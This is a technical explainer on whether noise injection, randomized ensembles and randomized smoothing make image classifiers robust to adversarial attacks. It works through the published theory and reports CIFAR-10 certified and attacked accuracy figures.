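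A network can also reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Suppose the correct class leads by s = 4 and the slope of s is 1. If training triples all the scores, the decision boundary does not move, but R falls by a factor of about 320. Adversarial training makes this harder, because the probabilities on attacked images tend to stay closer to 0.5. This may partly explain why noise of 0.1 gave almost no protection against IFGSM20 in networks trained only on clean images.

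Random noise also rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose. If noise with σ = 0.1 were added to the image itself, its component along any one direction would usually stay below 0.3, while a budget of 8/255 allows an l2 change of up to 1.74. Noise of this size can push the decision boundary away from the training images by a few tenths at most.

If regularisation were the main benefit, most of the gain should remain when the noise is turned off at test time. This holds for clean accuracy in *Neural SDE*, where Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.63% to 83.65% by adding noise only in training, and to 83.89% by keeping it at test time. The experiment by Ye and colleagues suggests that it does not hold for robust accuracy, since their retrained network, when run without noise, was less robust than the original. However, they added noise to the input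 image and retrained only small modules, so regularisation might still matter more in a network like EnResNet, which trains all its weights with noise in every block.

### Training on single draws for an average

RSE trains on one draw at a time but predicts with an average over draws. Liu and colleagues justify this with Jensen's inequality. If p is the probability that a random draw gives the true class, then

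−log E[p] ≤ E[−log p]

The right-hand side is the loss that noisy training lowers, and the left-hand side is the loss of the averaged predictor. If three draws give the true class probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, their average loss is 0.595, while the loss of their average probability is 0.568. Lowering the training loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the averaged predictor's loss. The inequality holds for every image, including attacked ones.

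Their derivation then replaces the true class with the predicted class, so the final bound concerns the confidence of the prediction, which can be high even when the prediction is wrong. Only the earlier bound, which uses the true class, supports the method.

Even that bound compares the average only with single draws from the same noisy network, so it gives no reason to expect a noisy network to be better than one without noise. The two sides differ by roughly Var(p)/(2·E[p]²), so averaging gains little when the draws agree. A lower loss also does not guarantee higher accuracy, since the average can be wrong even when most of the draws are right.

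### Stability: when a perturbation dies out

The Neural SDE argument follows the difference between two inputs through the layers. Liu, Xiao and colleagues model a noisy residual network as

dh = f(h, t) dt + G(h, t) dB

where h is the hidden state, f is the learned change and G sets the strength of the noise. B is Brownian motion, a random path whose steps over a time Δt are independent and have variance Δt. Start one copy at a clean image and another at an attacked image, and let both follow the same noise path. Subtracting the two equations shows how their difference e evolves:

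de = [f(h + e, t) − f(h, t)] dt + [G(h + e, t) − G(h, t)] dB

If the noise is multiplicative, meaning G = σh, the second bracket is σe. Liu, Xiao and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the long-run growth rate of ‖e‖ is at most L − σ²/2, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f. The difference therefore decays exponentially if σ² > 2L.

Their one-dimensional illustration is dx = x dt + σx dB. Without noise, x grows like eᵗ. For a noisy path, Itô's formula, the chain rule for Brownian motion, gives

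x(t) = x(0) · exp( (1 − σ²/2)t + σB(t) )

The term σB(t) typically grows only like √t, so whether x grows or decays in the long run depends on the sign of 1 − σ²/2, and x decays to zero if σ > √2 (about 1.41). The paper prints 1 − σ² in the exponent and puts the threshold at σ > 1, which contradicts its own theorem for L = 1. With σ = 1.2, the correct exponent is +0.28 per unit of time and x grows, while the printed formula gives −0.44. The simulation does not reveal the error because it uses σ = 2.8, where both formulas predict decay.

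A typical path can shrink while the average over paths grows. In this example the mean of x(t) is x(0)·eᵗ for every σ. With σ = 2.8 and t = 1, the median path shrinks to 5% of its starting value, but the mean still grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), and about 8% of paths grow by more than that. Class probabilities cannot exceed one, which limits the damage from the rare large paths, but this kind of noise makes some runs much more sensitive than they would be without it.

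The theorem does not support EnResNet. If the noise is additive, G does not depend on h, so it is the same for both copies and cancels from the equation for e. Only the bracket with f remains, so the difference evolves as it would without noise, except that f is evaluated along a noisy path. EnResNet scales its noise to the standard deviation of the block's output, but a small change to the image barely changes that standard deviation, so the noise still nearly cancels. Even if all of the noise were multiplicative, σ = 0.3 would satisfy the theorem only for L below 0.045.

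Giving both copies the same noise is a valid way to compare their averages, because each average is over all paths, however they are paired. With additive noise, however, this pairing hides the benefit. Suppose that f = 0 and the final layer jumps from 0 to 1 at some point. If the input changes by 0.03, the paired paths are still 0.03 apart when they reach the final layer, however strong the noise is. But with σ = 0.3 the change moves the average output by at most 0.04, whereas without noise it could move the output from 0 to 1. Additive noise helps by averaging the outputs of many paths, as in the diffusion argument, rather than by bringing the paired paths closer together.

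For multiplicative noise, the theorem covers differences of any size, so a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog also end up at the same point, and no final layer could tell them apart. Liu, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that very strong noise would remove useful features. A real network has to stop before that happens, but the theorem describes only the limit of infinite time and gives no estimate for a network of nine blocks.

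The proof also works only if one random number scales all coordinates of the hidden state together. In that case the guaranteed fluctuation of ‖e‖² is 4σ², and the proof requires this to exceed twice 2L + σ², the bound on its average growth rate. With independent noise in each of n coordinates, the guaranteed fluctuation is only 4σ²/n, so the requirement fails for every σ when n is two or more. Another proof might still succeed.

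### Averaging two classifiers or picking one

Neither argument explains why several networks should do better than one. To see why, we can compare an averaged ensemble with a randomized ensemble, which picks one member at random for each query. Suppose classifiers A and B distinguish cats from dogs, and an attacker alters a picture of a cat.

| Probability of "cat" from A | From B | Average | Averaged ensemble | Random pick |
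|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 | right | right half the time |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.475 | wrong | right half the time |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | wrong | always wrong |

An attack on A that leaves the probabilities at 0.20 for A and 0.90 for B fails against the average, because B's confidence outweighs A's error. If the attacker can push A down to 0.05, the average is wrong every time, while a random pick is still right half the time. As with noisy copies of one network, an attack that lowers both probabilities, here to 0.45, defeats the average. It also defeats a random pick.

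Picking one of two classifiers at random is like playing matching pennies. If the attacker can fool either classifier but not both at once, they have to guess which one the defender will use. Choosing by a fair coin flip then protects the image half the time, whereas either classifier alone would always fail.

### Randomization as a strategy

*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) remarks that random defences had worked in some settings but lacked theoretical arguments. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) gave an argument from game theory in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. In their game, a defender chooses a two-class classifier, and an attacker chooses a change to each image within the budget. The attacker's score is the share of images misclassified minus λ times the share altered, where λ is a penalty between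 0 and 1. In a variant, the penalty depends on the average size of the change.

The first theorem of Pinot and colleagues states that this game has no equilibrium without randomness. The best attack on a fixed classifier moves images near the boundary and leaves the rest unchanged. The defender can then do better by changing the labels near the boundary, but this exposes other images to attack. The result depends on penalising the attacker for moving images. Without a penalty, the attacker may push every image towards the boundary, and they show a case with two bell-shaped classes where the defender then has no reason to change the classifier.

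In the second theorem, A is any classifier and B is the defender's best reply to the best attack on A. The defender uses A with probability α and B otherwise. If α lies strictly between max(λ, 1 − λ) and 1, the attacker's best score is lower against the mixture than against A alone.

The condition α > 1 − λ explains the mixture's advantage. Altering an image that only B can get wrong causes an error with probability 1 − α, which is less than the penalty λ for altering it, so the attacker leaves it alone. Ordinary tests of robust accuracy have no such penalty. As λ approaches zero, α must approach one and the mixture turns into A, and at λ = 0 the theorem does not apply. The theorem also compares the mixture only with A, not with a fixed rule that combines A and B.

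Pinot and colleagues turned the idea into Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT). They trained network A adversarially, attacked it, and trained network B normally on the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, picking A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2 gave 55% robust accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network.

That figure cannot be the mixture's true robust accuracy. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) point out that BAT produces a B that an attacker can fool on every image. On the 58% of images where an attacker can fool A, the mixture can be right only when it picks B, which happens with probability 0.2. On the other 42%, the attacker can still fool B, so the mixture is right only when it picks A, with probability 0.8. The robust accuracy is therefore at most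 0.58 × 0.2 + 0.42 × 0.8, or about 45%.

### Why averaged gradients missed the attack

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) shows that EOT can fail even when the attack averages the loss exactly, as the attack on BAT did over A and B. For linear classifiers, the gradient of the average loss is a weighted sum of the members' gradients, so the attack targets a blended classifier that may not be in the ensemble.

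For example, suppose an image has two values, x₁ and x₂. Classifier A answers "cat" if x₁ + x₂ > 0, and classifier B answers "cat" if x₁ − x₂ > 0. A picture of a cat lies at (1, 0), and the l2 budget is 0.8. The averaged gradient points along x₁, so the attack moves the picture to (0.2, 0), where both classifiers are still right. Moving it towards A's boundary instead takes it to about (0.43, −0.57), where A is wrong and B is right, so a random choice between them fails half the time. The average loss is higher at (0.2, 0), so a better search for the highest average loss would not help. In the experiments on BAT, ten random restarts made the averaged attack slightly weaker.

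The averaged ensemble in this example is robust because its score is proportional to x₁, which puts its boundary at a distance of 1, beyond the attack budget. The averaged gradient is the right attack direction against an averaged ensemble, but not against a randomly chosen member.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each member, it estimates the nearest decision boundary, adds a step towards it to the current perturbation, and keeps the result if the expected accuracy does not rise. They prove that, for linear classifiers, if all members classify the original input correctly, ARC finds a perturbation that lowers the accuracy whenever one exists, though not necessarily the best one.

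On CIFAR-10, a BAT ensemble of two ResNet20s had a robust accuracy of 61.10% under the averaged attack and 40.71% under ARC. A single adversarially trained ResNet20 had 45.66% under PGD. The BAT ensemble under ARC was also less robust than the single network for the other four architectures tested. The best mixture always used network A alone, so the apparent gain from random choice came entirely from the weak attack.

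### When random choice helps

The failure of BAT does not rule out better randomized ensembles. In the 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag give the exact condition for two classifiers. Let η_A and η_B be their adversarial risks, meaning the share of images on which the best attack causes an error. Let P be the share of images on which an attacker can fool either classifier but not both with one change. Random choice has a lower risk than the better classifier if and only if

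P > |η_A − η_B|

The best probability is then one half, which gives a risk of ½(η_A + η_B − P). Otherwise the defender should always use the better classifier. If A and B both have a robust accuracy of 42% and P is 10%, the mixture reaches 47%, and each further ten points of P would add five points of robust accuracy.

For M classifiers with risks η₁ ≤ … ≤ η_M, the risk of any mixture is at least the smallest ratio η_k/k and at most η_M. A mixture of five classifiers with 42% robust accuracy each could thus reach 88% at best. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained five ResNet20s from different starting weights. Each had about 42% robust accuracy, and choosing among them at random gave 45.77%. Evidently, most changes that fool one of these networks also fool the others, or an attacker can adapt them to do so.

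A test that only checks whether an attack on one member transfers to another can miss this second possibility. In the 2022 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag examined three networks that another method had trained to make different mistakes. Each network kept about 87% accuracy under attacks aimed at the others but had no defence against attacks aimed at itself. By the bound above, random choice among the three could reach 67% accuracy. ARC reduced this to 14.88% by building single changes that each fooled several networks.

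Better training narrows the gap only slightly. BARRE, the 2023 paper's method, trains each new member on attacks against the whole mixture, including the new member. Five ResNet20s trained this way reached 47.35% under random choice, compared with 41.99% for a single ResNet20.

In the same experiments, averaging four ResNet18s trained with MRBoost, a training method for averaged ensembles, gave a clean accuracy of 85.07% and a robust accuracy of 52.15%. Picking one of the four at random gave 83.13% and 51.82%, and a single adversarially trained ResNet18 gave 80.96% and 48.72%. Averaging therefore improved robust accuracy by only 0.33 percentage points over random choice and clean accuracy by nearly two points, while requiring four times the computation per image.

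Random choice never has a higher risk than its worst member. Averaging can, as Dbouk and Shanbhag show with a counterexample that uses the same A and B as above. Two pictures of cats lie at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). A gives the first a score of +1 and the second −3, and B does the reverse. Each classifier gets one picture right, and still does under attacks with an l2 budget below 0.7. The average gets both wrong even before any attack, because the wrong score on each picture is larger in magnitude than the correct one. A random pick is right half the time on each picture.

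### Fixed rules that do at least as well

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extend the condition for two classifiers to any number, including the infinite family that noise creates. For each image they define the matching penny gap. This is the probability of picking a classifier that an attacker can fool individually, minus the largest probability that a single change can cover. If an attacker can fool each of three equally likely classifiers but at most two of them at once, the gap is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. They prove that

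risk of the mixture = average risk of the members − average gap

A mixture therefore beats its best member exactly when the average gap exceeds the difference between the average member risk and the lowest. For noisy copies of one network, that difference is small, because all draws follow the same distribution and have similar risks. Whether their average gap is large has to be tested experimentally.

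Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also prove that when there are only two classes, every random classifier has a deterministic counterpart whose adversarial risk is at least as low. Suppose the classes are "cat" and "dog". Let q(x) be the probability that the random classifier answers "cat", and consider the fixed rule that answers "cat" whenever q(x) is above a threshold t. If an attacker can push q down to 0.3 but no lower for some picture of a cat, the random classifier is still right with probability 0.3. The fixed rule is still right for every t below 0.3, which is 30% of all thresholds between 0 and 1. The same reasoning works for pictures of dogs, where the attacker pushes q up instead. The robust accuracy of the random classifier is thus the average of the robust accuracies of the fixed rules, so at least one threshold must do as well as the average.

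This theorem does not show that an ordinary averaged ensemble is at least as good, because the best threshold may be far from one half, and because q counts the members' votes while EnResNet averages their probabilities. For a randomized ensemble, the fixed rule is a weighted vote, which requires running every member. For noise on the input, it is a slight generalisation of randomized smoothing. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives another general method that removes the randomness from classifiers that add noise to their input and retains their performance.

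The fixed rule may also lie outside the family from which the members came. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four data points, one from class 1 with probability 1/2 and three from class 0 with probability 1/6 each. No linear classifier has a risk below 1/3 on these data, but a fair random choice between two linear classifiers has a risk of 1/4. A rule that assigns class 0 whenever either of these two classifiers does has a risk of at most 1/6, but it is not linear. They also show that random choice offers no advantage if the family contains all such combinations, meaning that its decision regions are closed under union and intersection.

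With three or more classes, a single threshold no longer describes the choice, and a random classifier can beat every fixed one. Suppose there is one picture each of a cat, a dog and a frog, all equally common, with each pair exactly twice the attacker's budget apart. An attacker can then reach the image halfway between any two pictures from either of them. A fixed classifier has to give each halfway image one label. The cat is safe only if both of its halfway images are labelled "cat", which exposes both the dog and the frog. The same applies to the other two animals, so no fixed classifier can protect more than one picture in three. A random classifier that gives each halfway image either of its two possible labels with equal probability is right half the time on all three pictures.

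In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study discrete data with more than two classes, and conclude that randomization can play a crucial role there. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the two-class theorem does not settle whether a random classifier could be the better defence on it. However, an advantage like the one in the three-picture example requires pictures of different classes that lie within two budgets of each other. It also disappears as the defender averages over more draws, because the averaged prediction approaches a fixed rule.

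## What can be proved about a noisy network's predictions

For some kinds of noise, researchers can prove that a noisy network's averaged prediction will not change if the image is altered by less than a certain amount. The proof covers every attack within that limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet. If averaging increases the proven robustness, the gain cannot be the result of testing against a weak attack.

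### How noise keeps two images close

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, ask how different a noisy network's outputs can be for an image x and an altered copy x′. They measure the difference between two probability distributions P and Q, with densities p and q, by the Rényi divergence

D_λ(P, Q) = 1/(λ − 1) · log ∫ q · (p/q)^λ

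The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical, and it grows as samples from the two become easier to tell apart. The order λ > 1 controls how much weight goes to outcomes that are much more likely under P than under Q. As λ approaches 1, it converges to the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Let ψ(x) be the output of all layers before the noise. After Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each coordinate, x and x′ give two normal distributions of the same shape with different centres, ψ(x) and ψ(x′). The divergence between them then has an exact value, λ‖ψ(x) − ψ(x′)‖₂²/(2σ²). Define the sensitivity Δ as the largest distance between ψ(x) and ψ(x′) for any two images within the attacker's budget of each other. It follows that

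D_λ ≤ λΔ² / (2σ²)

and if the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, σ² is the smallest variance in any direction.

The layers after the noise cannot increase this divergence, however steep they are, because they receive only the noisy values. No computation on a sample can make it easier to tell which of two distributions the sample came from (the data processing inequality). By contrast, the published gradient bound for EnResNet grows exponentially with the stretching in the blocks.

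### How much accuracy an attack can remove

For a classifier that answers from a single draw, accuracy means the probability of a correct answer, averaged over the test images. Pinot and colleagues prove in the 2019 paper that an attack can lower this accuracy by at most

1 − e^(−ε) · E[ e^(−H) ]

where ε is the bound on the divergence and H is the entropy of the output distribution, a measure of how evenly it spreads over the classes. This bound is loose, because it does not vanish when the attacker does nothing. If a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on every image, H is 0.33, and the bound allows a loss of 28 percentage points even at ε = 0. The proof compares two independent draws, and these sometimes disagree without any attack.

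The 2021 extension, *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, adds a bound without this defect. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For Gaussian noise this distance is at most

2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A wrong answer is an event, so accuracy cannot fall by more than this.

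Both papers add the noise directly to the image, so Δ is the l2 budget. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is about 82%, and the 2021 paper reports a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against l2 changes of up to 0.5. The total variation bound gives nearly the same figure, since 2Φ(0.5) − 1 is 0.38 and 82 − 38 = 44. (One theorem in the paper has σ in a denominator where its proof gives σ², but this barely affects the result.) These images have pixel values between −1 and 1, which doubles every distance, so on the usual scale from 0 to 1 the guarantee covers an l2 change of only 0.25. At the common l2 budget of 0.5 on that scale, guaranteed accuracy falls to about 14%, and there is no guarantee against an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

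In their 2019 paper, Pinot and colleagues also attacked a 28-layer wide residual network that they had trained with noise on the image. They used 20 steps of PGD, averaged each gradient over 80 draws, and set an l-infinity limit of about 7.7 levels out of 255. With noise of 0.32, the network's accuracy was 87.6% on clean images and 56.6% under attack. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% and 45.6%.

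There are good reasons to doubt that the noisy network was really more robust. An undefended network kept 38.4% accuracy under the same PGD attack, although attacks of this strength usually bring such networks close to zero. The noisy network's accuracy was also still falling quickly as the attack took more steps, from 72.0% at ten steps to 64.1% at fifteen and 56.6% at twenty. Pinot and colleagues warn that averaging over many more draws would weaken the results. They add, correctly, that accuracy can never fall below the proven bound, but that bound is zero at this budget.

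Results were worse on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, noise of 0.5 reduced clean accuracy from 79.1% to 55.3%, and accuracy under PGD was 30.8%. On ImageNet, a network with noise of 0.1 had 6.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 23.9% for an adversarially trained network.

### Noise deeper in the network

The bound holds for noise at any layer, but Δ then depends on how much the earlier layers magnify a change. If three layers can each double a distance, an l2 change of 0.5 can grow to 4 before it reaches the noisy layer. The noise strength σ means little without a limit on this magnification. For example, multiplying both a noisy layer's input and its noise by ten, then dividing the result by ten, makes σ ten times larger but doesn't change the network's behaviour.

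In their 2019 paper, Pinot and colleagues moved the noise from the image to the first hidden layer and found that the network tolerated far more of it. Noise of 1.55 in that layer gave 90.0% clean accuracy and 52.6% accuracy under PGD attack, while noise of 0.2 on the image gave 91.3% and 53.9%. The hidden-layer noise was nearly eight times as strong but brought no additional robustness.

RSE adds noise to the image as well as to later layers, so the bound applies to it without any assumption about the network. EnResNet first adds noise after the initial layer and the first block. The later noise cannot weaken a guarantee from the first, but Bao Wang and colleagues do not report how much these early layers magnify a change to the image. If they do not magnify it and the noise has standard deviation 0.1, an l2 change of 1.74 gives a total variation bound of 2Φ(8.7) − 1, which is practically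 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

EnResNet also violates an assumption of the theorem, because its noise strength depends on the image. The first noisy block outputs 16,384 numbers. If the noise is 1% stronger for one image than for another, that difference alone produces a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 1.6, as much as moving the centre of the distribution by 1.8σ.

### Randomized smoothing

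Randomized smoothing turns a noisy classifier into a fixed one. It adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs a base classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the class with the most votes. The 2021 paper shows that if the top class leads the runner-up by at least twice the total variation bound, no attack within the budget can change the winner.

Better analysis gives larger safe radii. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certification, lists three approaches. Lécuyer and colleagues (2019) used differential privacy, a theory of how noise hides the effect of a single database record. Li and colleagues (2019) used the Rényi divergence. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out the worst possible base classifier, and this approach has performed best.

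To see how their argument works, suppose the base classifier answers "cat" on a share p_A of the noisy copies. The classifier that loses this share fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. An l2 change of length r reduces its share from p_A to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ )

and no other classifier with the same p_A does worse. In the same way, the runner-up's share can rise from p_B to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The winner is safe until the two shares meet, at the radius

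R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

If all other votes go to one class, then p_B = 1 − p_A and R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The total variation argument gives only 0.33 for the same image.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) uses 100 noisy copies to determine the leading class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most 0.001. If this bound is no more than one half, the procedure abstains.

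The number of samples also caps the radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Five unanimous draws, the number used in an En5ResNet20 prediction, would give a lower limit of only 0.25. Certification needs a limit above one half, which takes at least ten unanimous draws.

### Why an l2 certificate misses the usual test

The usual l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an l2 change of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10. A certified l2 radius of 0.58 is a third of this, so it guarantees protection against every l-infinity attack only up to a budget of about 2.7/255.

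Certifying a radius of 1.74 with σ = 0.25 would require the base classifier to predict the top class on all but about two in a trillion noisy copies, and confirming this would take around four trillion samples. With σ = 0.5, 99.975% of copies is enough, and with σ = 1, 96% is enough. But stronger noise hides more of the image, so the base classifier makes more mistakes.

The best classifier that Horváth and colleagues tested at σ = 0.5 classified 25.0% of the test images correctly with a proven radius of at least 1.75, which is just large enough to cover the usual l-infinity budget. This certified accuracy is well below the accuracy that adversarially trained networks keep under actual attacks, although certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

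### Averaging networks before the vote

Horváth and colleagues pass each noisy copy of the image through all k networks and average the networks' raw scores. The class with the highest average gets that copy's vote. The combined networks form another base classifier, so the radius formula applies without change.

The benefit comes from lower variance. Let z be the lead of the top class over the runner-up in raw score on a noisy copy, with mean m and variance v over the noise. Averaging k similar networks leaves the mean lead at about m but changes the variance to

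v · (1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

where ζ is the correlation between two networks' responses to the same noise. If ζ = 1, the networks respond identically and averaging achieves nothing. If ζ = 0, the variance falls to v/k. In between, it approaches ζv as k grows.

When z is normally distributed and only two classes matter, the top class wins a share Φ(m/√v) of the votes, and the radius is σm/√v. If m = 1, v = 1 and σ = 0.25, a single network has a radius of 0.25. With ζ = 0.5, averaging ten networks reduces the variance to 0.55 and increases the radius to 0.34, and averaging infinitely many would increase it to 0.35. For any ζ, k networks achieve 1 − 1/k of the possible reduction in variance, so five achieve 80%. This is consistent with Horváth and colleagues' finding that three to five networks gave most of the gain.

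Averaging also evens out differences between training runs. If one network gives the correct class only a small lead on an image, networks with a larger lead raise the average. But if the average lead favours the wrong class, lower variance makes the wrong answer more consistent.

Drawing more noisy copies for a single network has no such effect, because it only improves the estimate of a fixed p_A. Horváth and colleagues modelled an example on trained ResNet20s, starting with one network and 1,000 noisy copies. Increasing the number of networks to 50 raised the expected certified radius by 191%, while using 50 times as many noisy copies with one network raised it by 28%. Similarly, in the shared-weights test of EnResNet, nearly all of the gain came from separate weights rather than extra draws.

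### How much certified accuracy the members add

Horváth and colleagues compared single 110-layer ResNets with ensembles of ten on 500 CIFAR-10 images, at σ = 0.5. They used three training methods. One trains on noisy images, Consistency also penalises predictions that change with the noise, and SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier.

| Training | Networks | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.75 |
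|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 1 | 0.535 | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 6.6% |
| Noisy images | 10 | 0.648 | 69.0% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.708 | 63.2% | 48.8% | 36.0% | 16.4% |
| Consistency | 10 | 0.756 | 65.0% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 19.8% |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 0.707 | 52.6% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 23.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 10 | 0.730 | 52.4% | 45.8% | 38.8% | 25.0% |

The average radius rises by 21% with the simplest training, but by only 7% and 3% with the other two methods. Consistency and SmoothAdv already make a single network respond more steadily to noise, which leaves less variance for averaging to remove. A single network trained with either method also has a larger average radius than ten averaged networks trained only on noisy images.

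Extra parameters do not explain the gain from averaging. Three ResNet20s trained on noisy images had a larger average radius than one ResNet110, though together they had only 47% of its parameters. With Consistency training, five ResNet20s were needed to exceed the ResNet110, and they had 79% of its parameters. On ImageNet, averaging three 50-layer ResNets with Consistency training raised the average radius from 1.022 to 1.108 at σ = 1.

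Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, describe the certified gain from standard ensembles as marginal, which matches the results for the better-trained networks in the table. They prove that an ensemble of sufficiently smooth models is certifiably robust if and only if its members have diverse gradients and a large confidence margin.

How much averaging helps can depend on the directions of the networks' gradients. Suppose two networks each give the correct class a lead of 1, and each lead has a gradient of length 2. If the leads change at a constant rate, an attacker needs an l2 change of 0.5 to erase either one. If the gradients point in the same direction, the average is no harder to attack. If they are at right angles, the averaged gradient has length 1.41, and the attacker needs a change of 0.71.

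Yang and colleagues' method, Diversity Regularized Training (DRT), rewards both properties during training. They report that it gives higher certified l2 robustness than earlier single networks and ensembles on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Ensembles also help with certificates that involve no random noise. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) reports that weighted combinations of three to five networks had lower clean error and lower verified error (the share of images without a proof of robustness). On CIFAR-10, an ensemble totalling 10 MB outperformed a single 40 MB network. When the networks had the same architecture, the best weights were nearly equal and a plain average did about as well.

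But certifying each member of an ensemble does not automatically certify the ensemble. A cascading ensemble consults its members in order and returns the first certified answer. Suppose that, on some image, member A has no certificate and member B has one for "cat", so the cascade answers "cat". On a slightly altered image, A may have a certificate for "dog", which changes the cascade's answer to "dog". *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, 2022) shows that the certificates of such cascades are unsound for this reason. Averaging the members first and then certifying the combined classifier avoids the problem.

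### The cost of certifying an ensemble

With the usual settings, certifying one image takes about 100,000 runs of a single network, or a million runs for an ensemble of ten. Horváth and colleagues reduce the number of runs in two ways. If the user fixes the required radius in advance, the procedure can start with 100 noisy copies of the image and continue to 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 only while the result is unclear. It can also skip the remaining networks when the first few agree.

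Together these changes made certifying an ensemble of ten networks 67 times faster at radius 0.25 with σ = 0.25, and 12 times faster at radius 1.5 with σ = 0.5, without reducing certified accuracy. An ensemble can then take less time to certify than a single network under the original procedure. But sampling in stages also speeds up a single network, by up to 33 times, so the ensemble is still slower when both use it.

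Training also takes more computation. According to *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), DRT takes several networks already trained for 150 passes through the data and trains them for another 150, using more memory because its loss includes gradients with respect to the image. The paper's alternative, which averages several output heads, needs less computation and also increased the average certified radius under three training methods.

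### Results from 2025 and 2026

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) trains five 110-layer ResNets, each with a different noise strength, to reproduce the softened class probabilities of a teacher network. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 37% for a single smoothed network, 46% for an earlier weighted ensemble and 49% for CEAR with weighted voting. At radius 0.75 the figures were 22%, 30% and 36%. Most of the gain thus came from using an ensemble at all. The comparison included no single network with the same teacher-based training, so it cannot show how much that training contributes. Processing 10,000 images took 162 seconds instead of 33.

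With σ = 0.25, no method certified anything at radius 1.0, as expected from the sampling limit of 0.95. At radius 1.75, which covers the usual l-infinity budget, CEAR reached at most 10%, with σ = 1. The 2021 ensemble with SmoothAdv training reached 25.0%, so progress on this measure has come from training the members against attacks rather than from more elaborate voting.

Sadig and colleagues also report that attacks with an l-infinity budget of 0.03 succeeded 46% of the time against CEAR and 97% of the time against a single network. These attacks targeted one ensemble member at a time. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed for other ensembles that such attacks can miss changes that fool several members at once, so the 46% figure is much weaker evidence of robustness than the certificates.

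Certified accuracy describes only the images tested. A separate line of theory concerns how well robustness carries over from training images to new ones. The 2021 extension of Pinot and colleagues' work gives a bound that grows with √(NK/n), where n is the number of training images, K the number of classes, and N the number of balls of the attack's radius needed to cover the training images. On CIFAR-10, only near-duplicates lie that close together, so N is close to n. With K = 10, the square root is about 3.2, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) studies smoothed votes with PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of weighted combinations of classifiers on new data.

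*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tries to avoid sampling by replacing the network near each image with a linear approximation and calculating the effect of the noise analytically. This makes certification nearly ten times faster. With uniform noise, it reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method. The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, and the usual l-infinity attack can reach an l1 distance of 96, far beyond this radius. A certificate calculated from a linear approximation applies to the real network only if the approximation's error has a proven limit.

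## The original experiments: noise, members and controls

EnResNet has no certificate like the one randomized smoothing provides, so the evidence for its robustness is its measured accuracy under attack. Bao Wang and colleagues trained plain networks, noisy networks and noisy ensembles by the same recipe and attacked them all in the same way. Their results include enough intermediate cases to estimate how much the noise, the averaging and the extra members each contribute.

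### Training and attacks

The experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation and ran adversarial training for 200 epochs, or passes through the other 45,000 images. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten at epochs 80, 120 and 160. For each network, they tested the version with the best validation accuracy, not necessarily the final one. The noise strength was 0.1 except in one experiment that varied it.

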